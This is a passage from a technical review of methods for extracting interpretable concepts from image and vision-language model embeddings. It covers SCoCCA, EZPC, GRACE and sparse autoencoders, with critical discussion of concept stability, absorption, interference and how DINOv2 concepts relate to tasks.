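SpLiCE brings images and words together only by subtracting two averages. *SCoCCA* uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical method for finding what two sets of measurements have in common. Let X contain centred image embeddings and Y the centred embeddings of the matching texts. CCA finds the matrices U and V that maximise

tr[(XU)ᵀ(YV)], subject to (XU)ᵀ(XU) = I and (YV)ᵀ(YV) = I.

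The first columns of U and V are the image direction and the text direction along which matching pairs correlate most strongly. Each later pair of columns gives the most strongly correlated directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The solution has a direct formula and needs no training.

The columns of U are good for detecting concepts but not for rebuilding embeddings. SCoCCA converts them into a dictionary C = UᵀΣ by multiplying them by the covariance matrix Σ of the image embeddings. It then approximates each new image embedding with a lasso that allows negative coefficients.

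This dictionary no longer consists of word embeddings, so the concept vectors need names again. To name them, SCoCCA averages the image embeddings in each labelled class and pairs every concept vector with one class to maximize the total cosine similarity between the concept vectors and their class averages.

The main experiment used 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and a larger version of CLIP than SpLiCE's main experiments:

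| Measure | SCoCCA | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy (CLIP: 0.75) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Cosine between original and rebuilt embedding | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Fall in a class's probability after removing its concept | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Rise in another class's probability after moving the coefficient to it | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Share of the squared coefficients in the ten largest | 0.30 | 0.89 |

SCoCCA is clearly better than SpLiCE at rebuilding and editing embeddings, but its explanations are much longer. Its accuracy was highest with about half the coefficients at zero. With one concept vector per class, that leaves roughly 250 active concepts per image. The ten largest account for only 30% of the total, whereas the top ten in SpLiCE account for most of the decomposition.

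The removal test also favours SCoCCA because its concepts correspond to the classes the test classifier predicts. In SpLiCE, removing "beagle" could leave "hound" and "dog" in place, so the class probability may fall only slightly even if all three words are appropriate.

### EZPC: explaining a prediction

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, decompose the score that CLIP gives to a class instead of the image embedding. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix B with one column bⱼ for each concept phrase, such as "has feathers". For an image embedding v and a class-name embedding t, the score is

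(vB)·(tB) = Σⱼ (v·bⱼ)(t·bⱼ).

Each term is one concept's contribution, which is large when both the image and the class name have large dot products with that concept's vector.

Training balances two losses. The matching loss keeps each column of B close to the text embedding of its phrase. The reconstruction loss penalises differences between the class probabilities from EZPC's scores and those from CLIP's. Despite its name, it doesn't rebuild embeddings. The reconstruction loss has a weight λ, usually 1.

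GPT-3 had written the phrases from class names for an earlier study, including 4,751 for ImageNet. Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on 80% of the classes in each data set and then tested it on all of them. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracy on the classes used in training and on the rest:

| Data set | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.270 |
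| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.389 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.300 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.282 |

EZPC performs nearly as well as CLIP and much better than SpLiCE, but this is weak evidence that the names of its concepts are accurate. EZPC scores each class as vBBᵀtᵀ, so any B for which BBᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix ranks the classes exactly as CLIP does, whatever the columns of B mean. Training with only the reconstruction loss gave 0.693 on ImageNet-100, the same as CLIP. Using the original phrase embeddings without training gave 0.

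The meaning of the columns therefore depends on the matching loss, and training moves them a long way. On average, a learned vector has a cosine of 0.65 with the embedding of its own phrase, which is lower than the average cosine of 0.69 between the embeddings of two different phrases. The researchers take the 0.65 as a sign that the vectors keep their meaning. This may still be true if all the vectors moved in a similar way and kept their relative positions. Comparing each vector with the embeddings of other phrases would help to settle this.

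Many of the top concepts fit the images. The class "cardinal" gets "a red crest on the head", for example, but also "a pack of dholes", which are Asian wild dogs. In a test on 5,000 images, removing the ten largest contributions changed 16.9% of predictions, while removing ten random ones changed 1.4%. Ozdemir and colleagues call this causal evidence about CLIP, but the test only shows that the largest terms matter to EZPC's own score, which is a sum of such terms. It doesn't show that the terms are named correctly. EZPC also chose the same class as CLIP for only 72% of images on ImageNet-1k, so for the rest it explains a different prediction from CLIP's.

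In the published comparison, EZPC took 5.9 milliseconds per image and SpLiCE took 339. SpLiCE's regression took only 4.5 milliseconds and CLIP about 5.8, so most of the difference must come from other parts of the SpLiCE program.

### GRACE: preserving distances between images

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, introduced GRACE, which learns one procedure for all images and tries to preserve the relations between them. It decomposes an image in four steps:

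1. Compute the cosine between the image and every word in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply each cosine by a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the image embedding. This is the calibration step, which should suppress redundant words.
3. Convert the results into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Add up the word vectors with these weights and apply a learned rotation, which is the same for every image.

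The rotation helps the sum reach the region where the images lie without changing the angles between words.

If A holds a batch of image embeddings scaled to length 1 and Ã their reconstructions, also scaled to length 1, the central part of the training objective is

‖ÃÃᵀ − AAᵀ‖².

The entries of AAᵀ are the cosines between pairs of image embeddings, and for vectors of length 1, preserving the cosines also preserves the distances. Reconstructions could preserve both and still point in entirely different directions from the originals, so another term makes each reconstruction most similar to its own image.

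One further term favours short lists of words, and another favours similar lists for images of the same category. This last term uses ImageNet's class labels, or activity labels for videos, so training GRACE requires labels, whereas SpLiCE needs none.

Peirone and colleagues trained the image version on ImageNet and tested it on other collections without further training. They trained a second version on 3.8 million short video clips. "Faithfulness" measures how well the reconstructions preserve the original model's predictions, and all figures are on a scale of 0 to 100:

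| Test | Original model | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.9 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, faithfulness | – | 51.3 | 60.2 |
| Flowers102, faithfulness | – | 26.1 | 41.8 |
| Food101, faithfulness | – | 51.8 | 66.8 |
| COCO, correct caption ranked first | 51.9 | 32.3 | 41.8 |
| EgoMCQ, choosing among clips from different videos | 84.9 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| Charades-Ego, recognising actions in video | 31.3 | 26.9 | 26.0 |

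GRACE beats SpLiCE on every test here except Charades-Ego, but it still loses a lot of information. Its accuracy on Flowers102 was 32.1%, about half of CLIP's 63.4%. The choice of vocabulary explains little of its lead on ImageNet, because it still reached 47.4% there when its words came from LAION captions, as SpLiCE's do.

Another test, ConVisBench, compares similarity scores for 610 pairs of videos with human ratings. Scores based on GRACE's word weights had an average correlation of 0.563 with the ratings, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE's. When the researchers instead compared the rebuilt embeddings with the videos' captions, GRACE scored lower than SpLiCE (0.415 versus 0.447), so its advantage on this test is limited to the word weights.

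In an experiment with a smaller vocabulary, giving the model more freedom to move the words improved its reconstruction of the embeddings but reduced its weights' agreement with human ratings. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map raised faithfulness on EgoMCQ from 77.9 to 79.9 but lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.510 to 0.483. Using no map at all lowered faithfulness to 67.1 and raised the correlation to 0.539.

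Peirone and colleagues also checked how often GRACE picks concepts that mean nearly the same thing. They grouped the LAION vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words, one of which contains "kitchen", "kitchen design" and "small kitchen". For each class, they took the 25 strongest concepts and counted how many clusters those concepts came from. The median was 16 clusters with the calibration step and 9 without it.

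Calibration clearly reduces repetition, but at the median of 16 groups, 9 of the 25 words still come from a group already on the list. If the clusters were equal in size, 25 random words would cover about 23 of them but would be useless as a description, so a higher count isn't always better. The check doesn't include SpLiCE, and it can't show whether the additional groups are relevant. For instance, GRACE's top words for "rickshaw" include "tokyo" and "flower delivery".

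### How to read a large coefficient

In SpLiCE, a large coefficient for "dog" means that the "dog" vector is part of a good approximation of the image in CLIP's shared image-text space. The coefficient depends on which other words are available, as in the "beach" and "seaside" example, on where the text encoder places the word, and on how the method shifts the word vectors to align them with the image vectors.

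SpLiCE's decompositions need cautious interpretation. For ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although all the photographs showed real people. The researchers attribute this to a bias in CLIP's representations or in the captions it learned from. The image encoder may represent people in kimonos as doll-like, or the text encoder may have placed "doll" near "kimono" because captions often mention both. In the second case, "doll" would be useful for the fit even if the image encoder detects nothing doll-like. The coefficient is the same in both cases, so it does not establish whether a concept is active for images, for texts or for both.

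Changing a coefficient gives stronger evidence than reading it. When the SpLiCE paper set the coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of faces, zero-shot accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Those coefficients therefore carried information that CLIP needs to match a face with a text about glasses. The experiment changes the encoder's final output, so it can't show which features the encoder used to produce that output.

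*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* uses SpLiCE's method to compare text prompts before and after training, but includes no such intervention. Peirone and colleagues state that they have not established a causal link between GRACE's concepts and the model's behaviour.

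## Sparse autoencoders and the stability of their concepts

SpLiCE takes its dictionary from a text encoder and solves a regression problem for every image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its dictionary from the embeddings, as k-means and NMF do, and computes the coefficients with a small trained network. It needs no text, so it works on DINOv2, and it can handle hundreds of millions of patch embeddings. Its main weakness is that training it twice on the same data can produce two quite different dictionaries.

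### From embedding to coefficients in one pass

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an embedding a into coefficients:

z = σ(aE + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights with one column per concept, b holds one learned constant per concept, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies the coefficients by the dictionary to give the reconstruction zC. NMF repeats its update many times to find the coefficients for a new image, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass through the encoder.

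Training usually starts from random values of E, b and C. The program takes a batch of embeddings, computes the reconstruction error, changes all three tables slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

Types of SAE differ mainly in σ. The oldest, often called "vanilla", sets negative scores to zero and penalizes the size of the coefficients, much as SpLiCE does. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each concept. TopK keeps the K largest scores for each embedding and sets the rest to zero, so the user directly chooses how many concepts can be active.

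K-means is close to a sparse autoencoder with K = 1. If the encoder has no constants and uses the concept vectors as weights, it assigns each embedding to the concept vector that has the largest dot product with it, and uses that dot product as the coefficient. This is the variant of spherical k-means that allows scaled copies of the centres. Ordinary k-means instead fixes the coefficient at 1. With a larger K, an image can belong to several clusters.

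An SAE can also have more concept vectors than the embedding has coordinates. Dhillon and Modha's least-squares formula fails in that case, because CCᵀ has no inverse and infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same reconstruction. An SAE's encoder returns one set, with few non-zero entries. In a space of 768 dimensions, 3,840 concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so some of them overlap. But if only a few concepts are active in a patch, overlaps with the inactive ones do not affect its reconstruction.

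The beach and dog photographs show this on a small scale. Take three concept vectors in two dimensions: (1, 0) for "beach", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.71, 0.71) for "dog on a beach". For an embedding (x, y), let the encoder compute the scores x − y, y − x and 2.12(x + y − 5), replace negative scores with zero, and keep the two largest:

| Photograph | Embedding | "Beach" | "Dog" | "Dog on a beach" |
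|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty beach | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach with a dog in the distance | (4, 3) | 1 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Dog close up, sea behind it | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 4.24 |
| Dog in a studio | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact for all four. However, the coefficient of "dog" is zero for the photograph with a distant dog, because the more specific concept is used instead. Researchers call this absorption. A dictionary with only "beach" and "dog" is also exact, with coefficients of 4 and 3 for that photograph, and it too has at most two active concepts. The two dictionaries therefore can't be ranked by their error or by the sparsity limit.

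### Comparing two runs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much this matters for image models. They embedded ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with four models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which resembles CLIP), a vision transformer and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network). They decomposed the embeddings with vanilla, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, semi-NMF and convex-NMF, each at five levels of sparsity. They ran each setting four times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

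As in the 2023 comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF, they pair up the concept vectors of two dictionaries, C and C′, and average the cosines. With every vector scaled to length 1, the formula is

Stability(C, C′) = max over pairings π of (1/k) Σⱼ cⱼ · c′_π(j)

The pairing π is the one that gives the highest average. The pairing is necessary because the order of concepts in a dictionary is arbitrary. A stability of 1 means that both runs found the same concept vectors.

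TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds had a stability of about 0.5, and changing 5% or 10% of the data instead gave similar results. Semi-NMF and convex-NMF were much more stable but reconstructed the embeddings less well, which extends the trade-off found in the 2023 comparison.

Fel and colleagues interpret an average cosine of 0.5, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts remain in the second run and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. But the average would also be 0.5 if every concept vector were 60 degrees from its partner and none recurred. In one of the paper's examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" was only a partial match, with a cosine of 0.58 with its counterpart in another run. A histogram of the cosines would show how common partial matches are.

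A score of 0.5 is still far above chance. Among 2,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, a vector's closest match typically has a cosine of only about 0.12. This baseline assumes that the vectors do not share a common direction, an assumption that matters for the remedy.

### Anchoring concept vectors to real embeddings

The proposed remedy restricts where concept vectors can be. An archetypal SAE requires

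C = WA

where no entry of W is negative and each row of W sums to 1. Every concept vector is then a weighted average of real embeddings. A cluster mean is the special case in which the members of one cluster have equal weights and all other embeddings have zero weight. Convex-NMF places the same restriction on its dictionary, so the new element is its combination with an SAE's encoder. The idea goes back to archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994.

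For the four photographs, the allowed concept vectors fill the area whose corners are the four embeddings. The average of the two mixed photographs, (3.5, 3.5), is allowed and points in the direction of "dog on a beach". Vectors such as (1, −1) are excluded at any scale. Fel and colleagues argue that this restriction prevents the dictionary from containing directions unrelated to anything the model produces.

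With more than 100 million patch embeddings, W would be far too large to train. The researchers therefore replace A with 32,000 k-means centres and keep them fixed while training W. Since centres are averages, they lie inside the data and miss its extremes, such as the empty beach in the photograph example. A relaxed version adds a correction of length at most δ to each concept vector, so the vector can lie slightly outside the region the centres enclose.

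On DINOv2, with 2,000 concept vectors and 90% of the coefficients at zero, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance of concept vectors from real embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
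| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed version appears to remove the trade-off, combining the accuracy of a TopK SAE with the stability of NMF.

Stable concepts could still be the wrong ones, so the paper adds two benchmarks. The "plausibility" benchmark takes the weight vector that a trained classifier uses for each class, finds the concept vector with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averages these similarities over the classes. With about 32,000 concept vectors, the average for a vision transformer rose from 0.29 with TopK to 0.50 with the relaxed version. For ConvNeXt it rose from 0.17 to 0.56. With 512 concept vectors, the relaxed version scored 0.12 on ConvNeXt, below TopK's 0.17. The benchmark may also favour concept vectors near the data, because a classifier's weights for "rabbit" probably point roughly towards the average rabbit embedding, and a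 dictionary built from cluster centres is likely to contain a vector close to that average.

The second benchmark uses 12 data sets of 2,000 collages. Each collage shows four objects, such as four kinds of gem, and each data set draws on 9 to 20 different objects. The dictionary has exactly one concept vector per object. For each object, the researchers find the concept and threshold that best predict whether it is in a collage. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 94.5% for the relaxed archetypal SAE, 94.8% for the strict one, 81.4% for TopK and 76.8% for k-means. The lower scores are less impressive than they look because, if the four objects in a collage are all different, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The archetypal SAEs lead by a wide margin, but in real collections the number of concepts is not known in advance.

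### The constraint or the starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the stability result. All the archetypal runs started training with the same dictionary, because they used the same k-means centres and W started as the identity matrix, which selects one centre per concept vector. The ordinary SAEs started with different random dictionaries.

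Brzozowski and Chung tested this with the published example code, which uses DINOv2 patch embeddings from photographs of rabbits. They compared the archetypal SAE with ordinary TopK SAEs, some of which also started from shared k-means centres. They report 1 minus the stability, converted here:

| SAE on DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.567 | 57.3% |
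| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.932 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the data better. The archetypal constraint is therefore not needed for high stability in this setting. The same comparison on Pythia-160M, a small language model, gave the same ranking.

A further experiment trained archetypal SAEs from different starting values of W to test whether the constraint pulls separate runs together. On Pythia, the average distance between a concept vector and its nearest counterpart in the other run (1 minus their cosine) fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 during training. With ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence.

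The criticism of what the original experiment can prove is convincing, but it rests on narrow evidence. The image experiment covers one class, the test with different starting values used only a language model, and the researchers did not try other settings. The results also do not affect the two benchmarks, which measure something other than agreement between runs.

Training a sparse autoencoder from the same initialization each time can reproduce its concepts, but agreement between those runs is not evidence that the data determine the concepts.

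Brzozowski and Chung also found that the cosines can be inflated by a direction common to all the embeddings, the same effect that makes unrelated CLIP images look similar. The k-means centres of the DINOv2 embeddings had an average cosine of 0.298 with one another, which fell to −0.001 after centring. *Archetypal SAE* states that the data were standardised, which would remove the common direction, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They centred the data in their own comparison, so the table above is not affected.

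Other remedies change the encoder or replace it. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), a companion paper, requires the dot product of each concept's encoder weights and its concept vector to equal 1. On two language models, this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding, which fits the coefficients to each embedding instead of computing them with a one-pass encoder. On CLIP, groups of similar concept vectors had more consistent sizes and centres across runs than with SAEs, especially when the groups were small.

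### Testing concepts with edited images

A concept that recurs in every run may still not match anything a person would recognise. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues compared SAE concepts with human labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of whole images, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concept vectors. The images came from CUB, where birds are labelled with 312 attributes, and COCO, where 80 kinds of object are labelled.

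For each label, the researchers pick up to three concepts that together best predict it, counting the label as present if any of them is active. They measure the match by F1. Larger dictionaries offer more candidates, so even an untrained SAE scores higher as its dictionary grows. To correct for this, they subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's.

A good match could still come from things that occur together. One concept matched to "sports ball" had four top images that were all about tennis, and one of them showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. After checks, they kept 2,933 pairs in which a bird's attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 pairs in which an object disappears. For the birds, the score is

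Δadd − Δrem

where Δadd is the average change in the activity of the concepts matched to the new attribute, and Δrem is the same for the old attribute. Activity is 1 if any matched concept is active and 0 otherwise. For removed objects, only the second term applies. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. With TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match improved up to 2,048 concept vectors, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response declined beyond about 1,000 concept vectors for TopK and a close variant, but for JumpReLU it declined only at 4,096. The decline was milder on DINOv2, where the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries, did best on birds at the largest sizes.

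The ratio of concept vectors to embedding coordinates does not explain this pattern. DINOv2 embeddings have only 384 coordinates, so a dictionary of 4,096 vectors gives a ratio above ten, which is higher than for CLIP. Overfitting may contribute on CUB, a small collection, where test error rose with dictionary size for two of the four SAE types. The edits are also imperfect. Reviewers in a blind check rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic filter, and in 21% of cases, concepts matched to an unedited attribute also changed in activity. The study supports choosing a moderate dictionary size, but the best size depends on the model, the data and the type of SAE.

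### Concepts in pieces

When the rows of A are image patches, an SAE processes each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the total loss unchanged, so nothing in the training objective favours using the same concept across all the patches of a lawn. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes SAEs break up visual concepts. Several concept vectors may split one object between them, and a concept's map may have holes inside the object it should cover.

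The assumption that patches are independent is false for DINOv2. Mencattini and colleagues predicted each patch's embedding from its neighbours and, separately, from the same number of randomly chosen patches in the same image. The neighbours explained more of the variance, so position carries information beyond the image's general content.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the dictionary into two parts. The encoder estimates the coefficients of the first part from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses the second part to describe what remains in the patch itself, such as an edge or a small object. The training loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the first part and similarities in the second.

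The researchers first tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using 300 matched comparisons for each of four types of SAE. With TopK, the spatial version recovered the pattern of active concepts better in every comparison, but it always explained less of the variance. They then used DINOv2 embeddings of ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and labelled every region:

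| Measure (TopK, DINOv2) | Standard SAE | Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the best concept for each label, as a percentage of a trained classifier's | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |

Region coherence measures how much more similar the coefficients are within a labelled region than across its border, for patches the same distance apart. The spatial penalty directly encourages this similarity, so some of this improvement is expected. The gain in F1 is better evidence, although smooth maps also tend to score higher when labels cover continuous regions. The standard SAE explained more variance, especially in fine detail. Its lead was 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and 0.37 for those that vary quickly.

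Fragmentation could also contribute to instability. If several concept vectors split something like a lawn between them, and the loss does not favour one split over another, different runs may split it differently. The study compares types of SAE, not the concepts found by different seeds, so it does not show whether this happens.

### Concepts that overlap

A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions must contain vectors that are not perpendicular, and researchers often measure the resulting interference by their cosines alone. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that an overlap has no effect if the two concepts are never active together. They define the effective interference between concepts i and j as

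Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the two concept vectors, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their coefficients on those inputs.

This quantity appears in the squared length of a reconstruction. The photograph (4, 3) has a squared length of 25. If the photograph is described as 4 "beach" plus 3 "dog", which are perpendicular, the squared length splits into 16 + 9. If it is described as 1 "beach" plus 4.24 "dog on a beach", the squared length splits into 1 + 18 + 6, where the 6 comes from the overlap between the two concepts. Removing "beach" from the second description lowers the squared length by 7, although "beach" contributes only 1 on its own. The effect of deleting a concept therefore depends on which other concepts are active.

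Costa and Tolooshams measured interference in SAEs with 16,384 concept vectors and 40 active concepts, trained on Pythia-160M. In standard SAEs, where the encoder's weights are separate from the dictionary, positive and negative interference totalled about 40–50% of the reconstructions' squared length, but partly cancelled to leave 15–25%. During training, the overall overlap between concept vectors rose while effective interference fell from its peak, so the SAEs mainly separated concepts that were active together.

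SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits showed similar patterns, but CLIP and DINOv2 were not tested. Interference can be positive, meaning that two components point partly the same way and reinforce each other. This may be useful if the concepts are related.

### Equally good descriptions, or failures?

Two SAEs can learn different dictionaries without either having failed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of concepts recurred across seeds in a large SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, one dictionary could describe a set of photographs with "beach" and "dog", another could add "dog on a beach", and both would be correct.

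If so, concepts that fail to recur should still describe the same part of the embedding space in every run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, changing only the starting values. A concept counted as recurring in another run if that run contained a vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the concepts recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average rate of 75% does not show this split, and an average cosine would not show it either.

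The unstable concepts from one run largely lay in the same subspace as those from another. An artificial example shows how this can happen. Its data came from 100 concept vectors in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the vectors in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but those in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker, because its unstable concepts spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length.

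Removing unstable concepts harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable concepts to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable concepts often responded to word fragments or punctuation. This is consistent with some instability coming from interchangeable descriptions and some from concepts of little importance.

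A control with an untrained network helps identify outright failure. Most of the stable concepts disappeared when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, yet automatic explanations of these SAEs' concepts could still score well. Checking whether a concept is stable therefore requires repeating the training run, even if the concept has a plausible name.

Stability also depends on the settings, so low stability may reflect the SAE more than the model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable concepts was about 64% with 64 active concepts, 56% with 128 and almost zero with 256. Vanilla SAEs were more stable than TopK but less accurate in both the DINOv2 and the GPT-2 comparisons. However, Brzozowski and Chung cite another study that found TopK more consistent.

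For image models, the most direct evidence would come from applying the same interventions to several runs. If two dictionaries differ but both respond correctly when an editor removes a dog from an image, they are alternative descriptions. Concepts that don't recur across runs and don't respond to the edits are more likely to be artefacts of training. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) runs a related test on DINOv2. It pairs concepts from different seeds and tests whether removing them has the same effect on the model's output. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

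The coefficients need checking as well as the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the coefficients can change between runs even when the concept vectors are fairly stable. Two SAEs could then have similar vectors for "dog" but give them nonzero coefficients on different photographs.

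## What the extracted concepts say about how models organise images

Researchers use Z and C to make claims about the model, for example that it represents outlines separately from objects or represents black and white as opposites. They base most of these claims on the size and frequency of the coefficients, the angles between concept vectors, which concepts occur together, or how much each concept contributes to a task.

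The autoencoder dictionary for the beach and dog photographs has vectors for "beach", "dog" and "dog on a beach". Suppose a classifier's "dog" score is simply an embedding's second coordinate. The four quantities are then:

| Quantity | Source | "Beach" | "Dog" | "Dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coefficient | Z | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Cosine with "dog" | C | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average product with the "dog" coefficient | Z | 0 | 6.5 | 1.06 |
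| Average contribution to the "dog" score | Z, C and the classifier | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this table, "beach" and "dog" never occur together. A dictionary with only those two vectors is equally exact, but under it the two concepts occur together in two of the four photographs, and the contribution of "dog" doubles to 3. The embeddings and the classifier are the same in both cases, so some of these numbers describe the dictionary rather than the model.

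### Which DINOv2 concepts serve which task

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) decomposed the embeddings that a 768-dimensional version of DINOv2 produces for about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. They used an archetypal SAE, which builds each concept vector as a weighted average of real embeddings. Each photograph gives 261 embeddings: 256 for patches, one for the class token and four for registers, which are extra vectors that correspond to no part of the image. The dictionary has 32,000 concept vectors, or about 42 per dimension. An embedding uses eight concept vectors on average, and the reconstructions explain over 88% of the variance.

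To connect concepts with tasks, the researchers took linear models that predict an image's class, the object each patch belongs to (segmentation) or the distance to the camera (depth). For an output with weights w, they averaged the concept contribution zⱼ(cⱼ·w) from the 2023 comparison over all embeddings, which gives

(average of zⱼ) × (cⱼ·w).

The last row of the table above measures how much a concept adds to a score, which is different from how well it separates classes. A concept with the same coefficient in every image can add a lot to the "rabbit" score without helping tell rabbits from foxes.

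Classification used much more of the dictionary than segmentation or depth. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because classification has more outputs. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 weight vectors, so it can use more concepts even if the model does not organise its embeddings by task.

The 100 most important concepts for each task were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts were. The researchers interpret this as a sign that each task has its own small subspace. However, the selection favours concept vectors that point towards the same weights, which can itself make them similar. For example, two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the weight vector, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.25 with each other. Concepts selected with random weights would be a better control than randomly chosen concepts.

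The top 50 concepts for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects. For depth, the researchers edited images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant concepts responded. One group responded mainly to warping and to a filter that keeps only fine detail, and they named it "projective geometry". A second responded to blurring and to a median filter, which smooths small areas, and they linked it to changes in texture. A third responded mainly to the median filter, and they linked it to shadows. Many concepts responded to several kinds of edit. The names are interpretations of the measured responses, and a median filter removes fine texture as well as soft shading, so a response to it could reflect either.

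Hundreds of concepts were active only on registers and seemed to encode properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. Only one concept was active exclusively on the class token. The class token can also share concepts with patches or registers, so the low count doesn't imply that the token contains little information.

### Concepts that are active away from the object

For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important concepts is active almost everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, it covers the grass around the rabbit, but it disappears if the rabbit is removed. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

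There is good evidence that background patches contain information about the object. To find out what a concept active in the background depends on, researchers hid random parts of the image, using 8,000 masked versions for each explanation. For each location, they averaged the concept's activity over the versions in which that location was visible. The locations that mattered most were on the animal, even though a map of where the concept is active would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

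The researchers interpret the concept as a learned negation, meaning roughly "not the object, but the object exists". The autoencoder's sparsity limit could produce the same map. Only a few concepts can be active on a patch, and on the rabbit itself, these may be concepts for ears or fur. The "Elsewhere" concept would then have a coefficient of zero there even if the patch's embedding had a high dot product with the concept's vector. Comparing the encoder's scores before it discards the smaller ones would help distinguish these explanations.

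### Angles and co-occurrence

If a model packs many independent concepts into few dimensions, the concepts' vectors should be as close to perpendicular as possible. Fel and colleagues computed a set of 32,000 vectors spread almost as evenly as 768 dimensions allow, with no two having a cosine above 0.066 in absolute value. The learned dictionary had far more pairs with large cosines than this set, and more than a set of random vectors. The researchers conclude that the concepts form clusters.

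The method alone would produce some of this pattern. The concept vectors are averages of real embeddings, which vary much more in some directions than in others, so even random averages of the same embeddings would have larger cosines than random vectors. The researchers acknowledge that this uneven variance could lead the autoencoder to place more concept vectors in the directions with the most variance.

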